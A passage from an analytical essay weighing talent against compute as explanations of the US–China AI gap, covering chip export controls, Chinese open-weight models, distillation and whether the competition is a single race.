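Money may not be enough to change this. On the podcast, Ma recalled a survey on Chinese social media in which AI researchers greatly valued the freedom to pursue ideas they find interesting, though he warned that he might be misremembering it. He thought the United States still had that culture "by default". China's recent rules could sharpen the contrast. The News International reports that since 15 September 2026 China has restricted exit for people who violate its export controls. Foreign researchers with offers from Beijing and Chinese researchers in California who are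 thinking of going home now have to consider how easy it would be to leave China.

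## Chips, Chinese AI firms and the idea of a race

Ma and Yang do not say which country leads in each of their five layers of AI, but other analysts assess several of them. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, counts enormous energy resources among China's strengths but describes its best AI chips as much less capable than America's and falling further behind. American companies also outspend Chinese ones on infrastructure, the data centres that house the chips. Kyle Chan reports in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have together announced $650 billion of AI spending for the year.

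In AI applications, the United States leads in software and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves), while China leads in AI built into physical products, according to the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). The remaining layer, models, is the one Ma cares about most.

### How close Chinese models are

Ma and Yang describe Chinese open-weight models as close behind American frontier models but do not say by how much. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put the gap at two or three months in spring 2026, down from 12–14 months. The gap still appeared small in July 2026, when The Straits Times reported that Moonshot's new model, Kimi K3, had been ranked alongside the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

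A gap of two or three months is hard to measure. If American labs release a frontier model every few months, the gap is about one release, and its measured size depends on whose model came out last. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are American. These comparisons also leave out models that labs have built but not released.

The open-weight models that Ma and Yang describe may not stay open. In *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) doubts that China's most powerful models will remain freely downloadable. Hsu writes in *China’s AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don’t Panic* that Chinese authorities have reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access. If the labs stop publishing their models, outsiders will find it harder to tell how far behind the labs are.

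### Why more researchers have not meant better models

Ma's argument has never depended on talent alone being enough. On Odd Lots in 2024, he listed three things an AI industry requires: training data, skilled people and compute, which is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, used to train and run models. He said MacroPolo chose to study people because nobody had really looked at that side. An American lead in models is consistent with this list, even though China employs more elite AI researchers than the United States. The lead fits less well with his and Yang's later claim that competition over models is essentially competition for talent.

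The obvious alternative explanation is compute. At a congressional hearing covered in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*, Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the Silverado Policy Accelerator think tank, called it the most important input. Feith also expects it to be decisive, because more chips let a lab train larger models and run more experiments. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 research note, starts from a gap of about six to one between the compute installed in the United States and that available to Chinese firms.

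Since China also has about 1.2 elite researchers for every one in the United States, the average elite researcher in America has roughly seven times as much compute as one in China. This figure is crude, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers and a professor may have access to hardly any. It still indicates how much longer a researcher in Beijing might wait to test a good idea. DeepSeek's chief executive said in an interview translated by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were.

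Talent could also explain the American lead, if NeurIPS authorship is too broad a measure of top talent. Most of the top 2% of researchers worked in the United States in MacroPolo's latest count, from 2022, which misses people at closed labs who do not publish. If the lead depends on a few hundred people and most of them live in California, chips need not be part of the explanation.

Both sides can cite DeepSeek as evidence. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) studied the 223 researchers named on the company's five main papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. But CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a report that High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, had over 10,000 Nvidia A100s by mid-2022, when these were the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other Chinese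 companies had as many, all of them technology giants. DeepSeek probably could not have competed without the chips, but they do not explain why it did so well compared with the other four.

Meta is a comparable case in the United States. It is one of the four big spenders on data centres, yet Chan notes that Alibaba's Qwen models have overtaken its Llama models in popularity. Popularity is not the same as capability, but a lack of compute can hardly explain Meta's trouble.

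On this evidence, compute seems to better explain why the United States still leads, and talent why its lead has shrunk. China's share of elite researchers rose after 2022, and the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed even as Washington restricted chip exports to China.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also have helped to narrow the gap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported that others distilled their models, and Anthropic named DeepSeek among those responsible. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only so far and does not fully explain Chinese progress, because Chinese labs have also published innovations that American researchers recognise as real.

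Chinese firms also had more compute than the restrictions would suggest. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. If each chip needs a little over a kilowatt, including its server and cooling, that is around a million chips. Chinese firms rented computing power abroad as well. That they caught up despite the restrictions is therefore weaker evidence for talent than it first appears.

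A better test began in November 2026, when new US rules prohibited data centres outside the United States from supplying Chinese clients with significant computing power without a licence. Kok, Yew and Ng (2026), in *Jensen Huang is back*, cite an estimate that such centres provide about 30% of the AI compute available to Chinese firms. Losing all of it would widen the compute gap from six to one to almost nine to one, without changing China's pool of researchers. If Chinese models fall further behind over the next year or two, compute was probably the tighter constraint. Tencent has already warned that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop.

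Comparing Chinese companies with each other would be even more informative, because American labs might speed up for unrelated reasons. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba are best placed because they invested early in domestic data centres, while start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax would have to rent from these rivals. If the start-ups keep their researchers and still fall behind the larger companies, a lack of talent will be an unlikely explanation.

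### Ma on compute and Chinese companies

An Odd Lots host asked Ma whether America's advantage in computing power attracts researchers from China, given US restrictions on chips. Ma said it could be one factor but put more weight on research freedom. He takes no position in that interview or in the 2026 study on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

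Ma thought Baidu had "basically become an AI company", with a focus on self-driving cars, though he was not sure it had got any further than Google. He mentioned investments by Tencent and ByteDance, and pointed out that Huawei had entered the top 25 institutions for AI research in 2022. He also said that Chinese venture capital had moved from software towards hardware, and expected some little-known start-ups to invest heavily in AI.

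That last guess has held up well. The two companies Ma singled out in 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot, are both start-ups and both short of chips. Kok and colleagues report that DeepSeek faces a wait of more than a year for the latest Chinese chips.

### Do export controls work?

Supporters of controls argue that they slow China by limiting its compute. Chris McGuire, a former US official, makes this case in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and disputes that China is close to catching up in chipmaking. SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, is already running at 98% of capacity, so it cannot quickly replace the chips Nvidia no longer sells to China.

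Critics reply that Chinese firms have learned to cope with scarcity. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, accepts that the controls bought time but argues that they also led Chinese companies to develop workarounds and an innovation system independent of the West. Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns that tighter controls would make China self-reliant sooner.

Supporters and critics of US chip export controls tend to focus on different measures. Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's chipmaking, the quality of its models and its share of the AI infrastructure market. Supporters have the stronger case on chipmaking, while critics can point to the quality of China's models.

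It is also doubtful how much of the push for self-reliance comes from the controls. The FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that Xi Jinping's drive for technological independence predates the controls. Beijing's conduct partly supports this. According to Kok and colleagues, Beijing withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips and urged firms to use Chinese ones.

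Rhodium Group estimates how the compute gap would develop if Washington let Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies, and how it would develop if Washington instead enforced strict controls on remote access, smuggling and sales of the H200.

| US policy | US compute as a multiple of China's, 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
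| Rental through US companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

If strict controls make Chinese chip production take off, as critics argue, the compute gap in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as if Washington had allowed rental and Chinese production had grown slowly. The United States would also have had a larger lead in 2027. On these estimates, the argument that controls backfire has to depend on what happens after 2030, or on harms other than a smaller compute lead, such as lost sales and Chinese retaliation.

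### One race or several

Ma and Yang use the word "race" in their title, ask who is "ahead" and describe the competition as fierce. Their data complicate the idea of a race, because the two countries draw on the same people. Sheehan and Zhuang describe America's strength in AI as "built on Chinese talent".

The two countries also share ideas. Kaiming He's paper on deep residual learning came out of Microsoft's Beijing lab, so it would be odd to credit it to only one country. According to 凤凰网, *Nature* found it to be the most cited research of this century. The Quincy Institute describes a competition between systems for developing talent, in which America's edge has been its openness, and rejects the idea of a zero-sum race for individual scientists.

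Chan goes further than Ma. He thinks American companies are chasing artificial general intelligence, AI that can match or exceed people at most cognitive tasks, while Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical things. They have become good at getting more out of limited hardware. Alibaba, for example, stores its models' numbers at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, and Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Chinese companies are also expanding robotaxi services and preparing to make humanoid robots by the thousand. Chan attributes all this partly to chip shortages and partly to government policy.

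Efficiency is the least convincing of Chan's separate races. Chinese labs economise on compute largely because they cannot get more of it, and they use the savings to compete at the frontier. By Chan's own account, DeepSeek's V3.2 nearly matched GPT-5 on complex reasoning. A country could, however, lead in adoption and physical products with models that are several months old. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, Chen also argues that talk of a race obscures what the two countries are really contesting, and stresses the spread of AI through the economy. Ma made a similar point in 2024, suggesting that success in robotics would be a strong sign of each country's relative capabilities.

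The case for a single contest rests on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Rhodium Group thinks that models can't yet build their successors without human help, but may soon be able to. If the first country to reach that point gains a lead that keeps growing, robotaxis and download counts will matter much less. Anthropic and many China hawks therefore want to use America's compute advantage now. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety's sake only if China does too.

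The Asia Society doubts that the race has a finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. Huang, too, regards AI self-improvement as another step in ordinary development. There are commercial interests throughout this argument. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race with China benefits the AI companies that promote it.

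If AI began improving itself and took over most research, a country's chips would largely determine how much research it could do, and the location of the few thousand human authors Ma counts would matter less. When an Odd Lots host asked in 2024 whether AI might end up developing itself, Ma said he could not see that far into the future.
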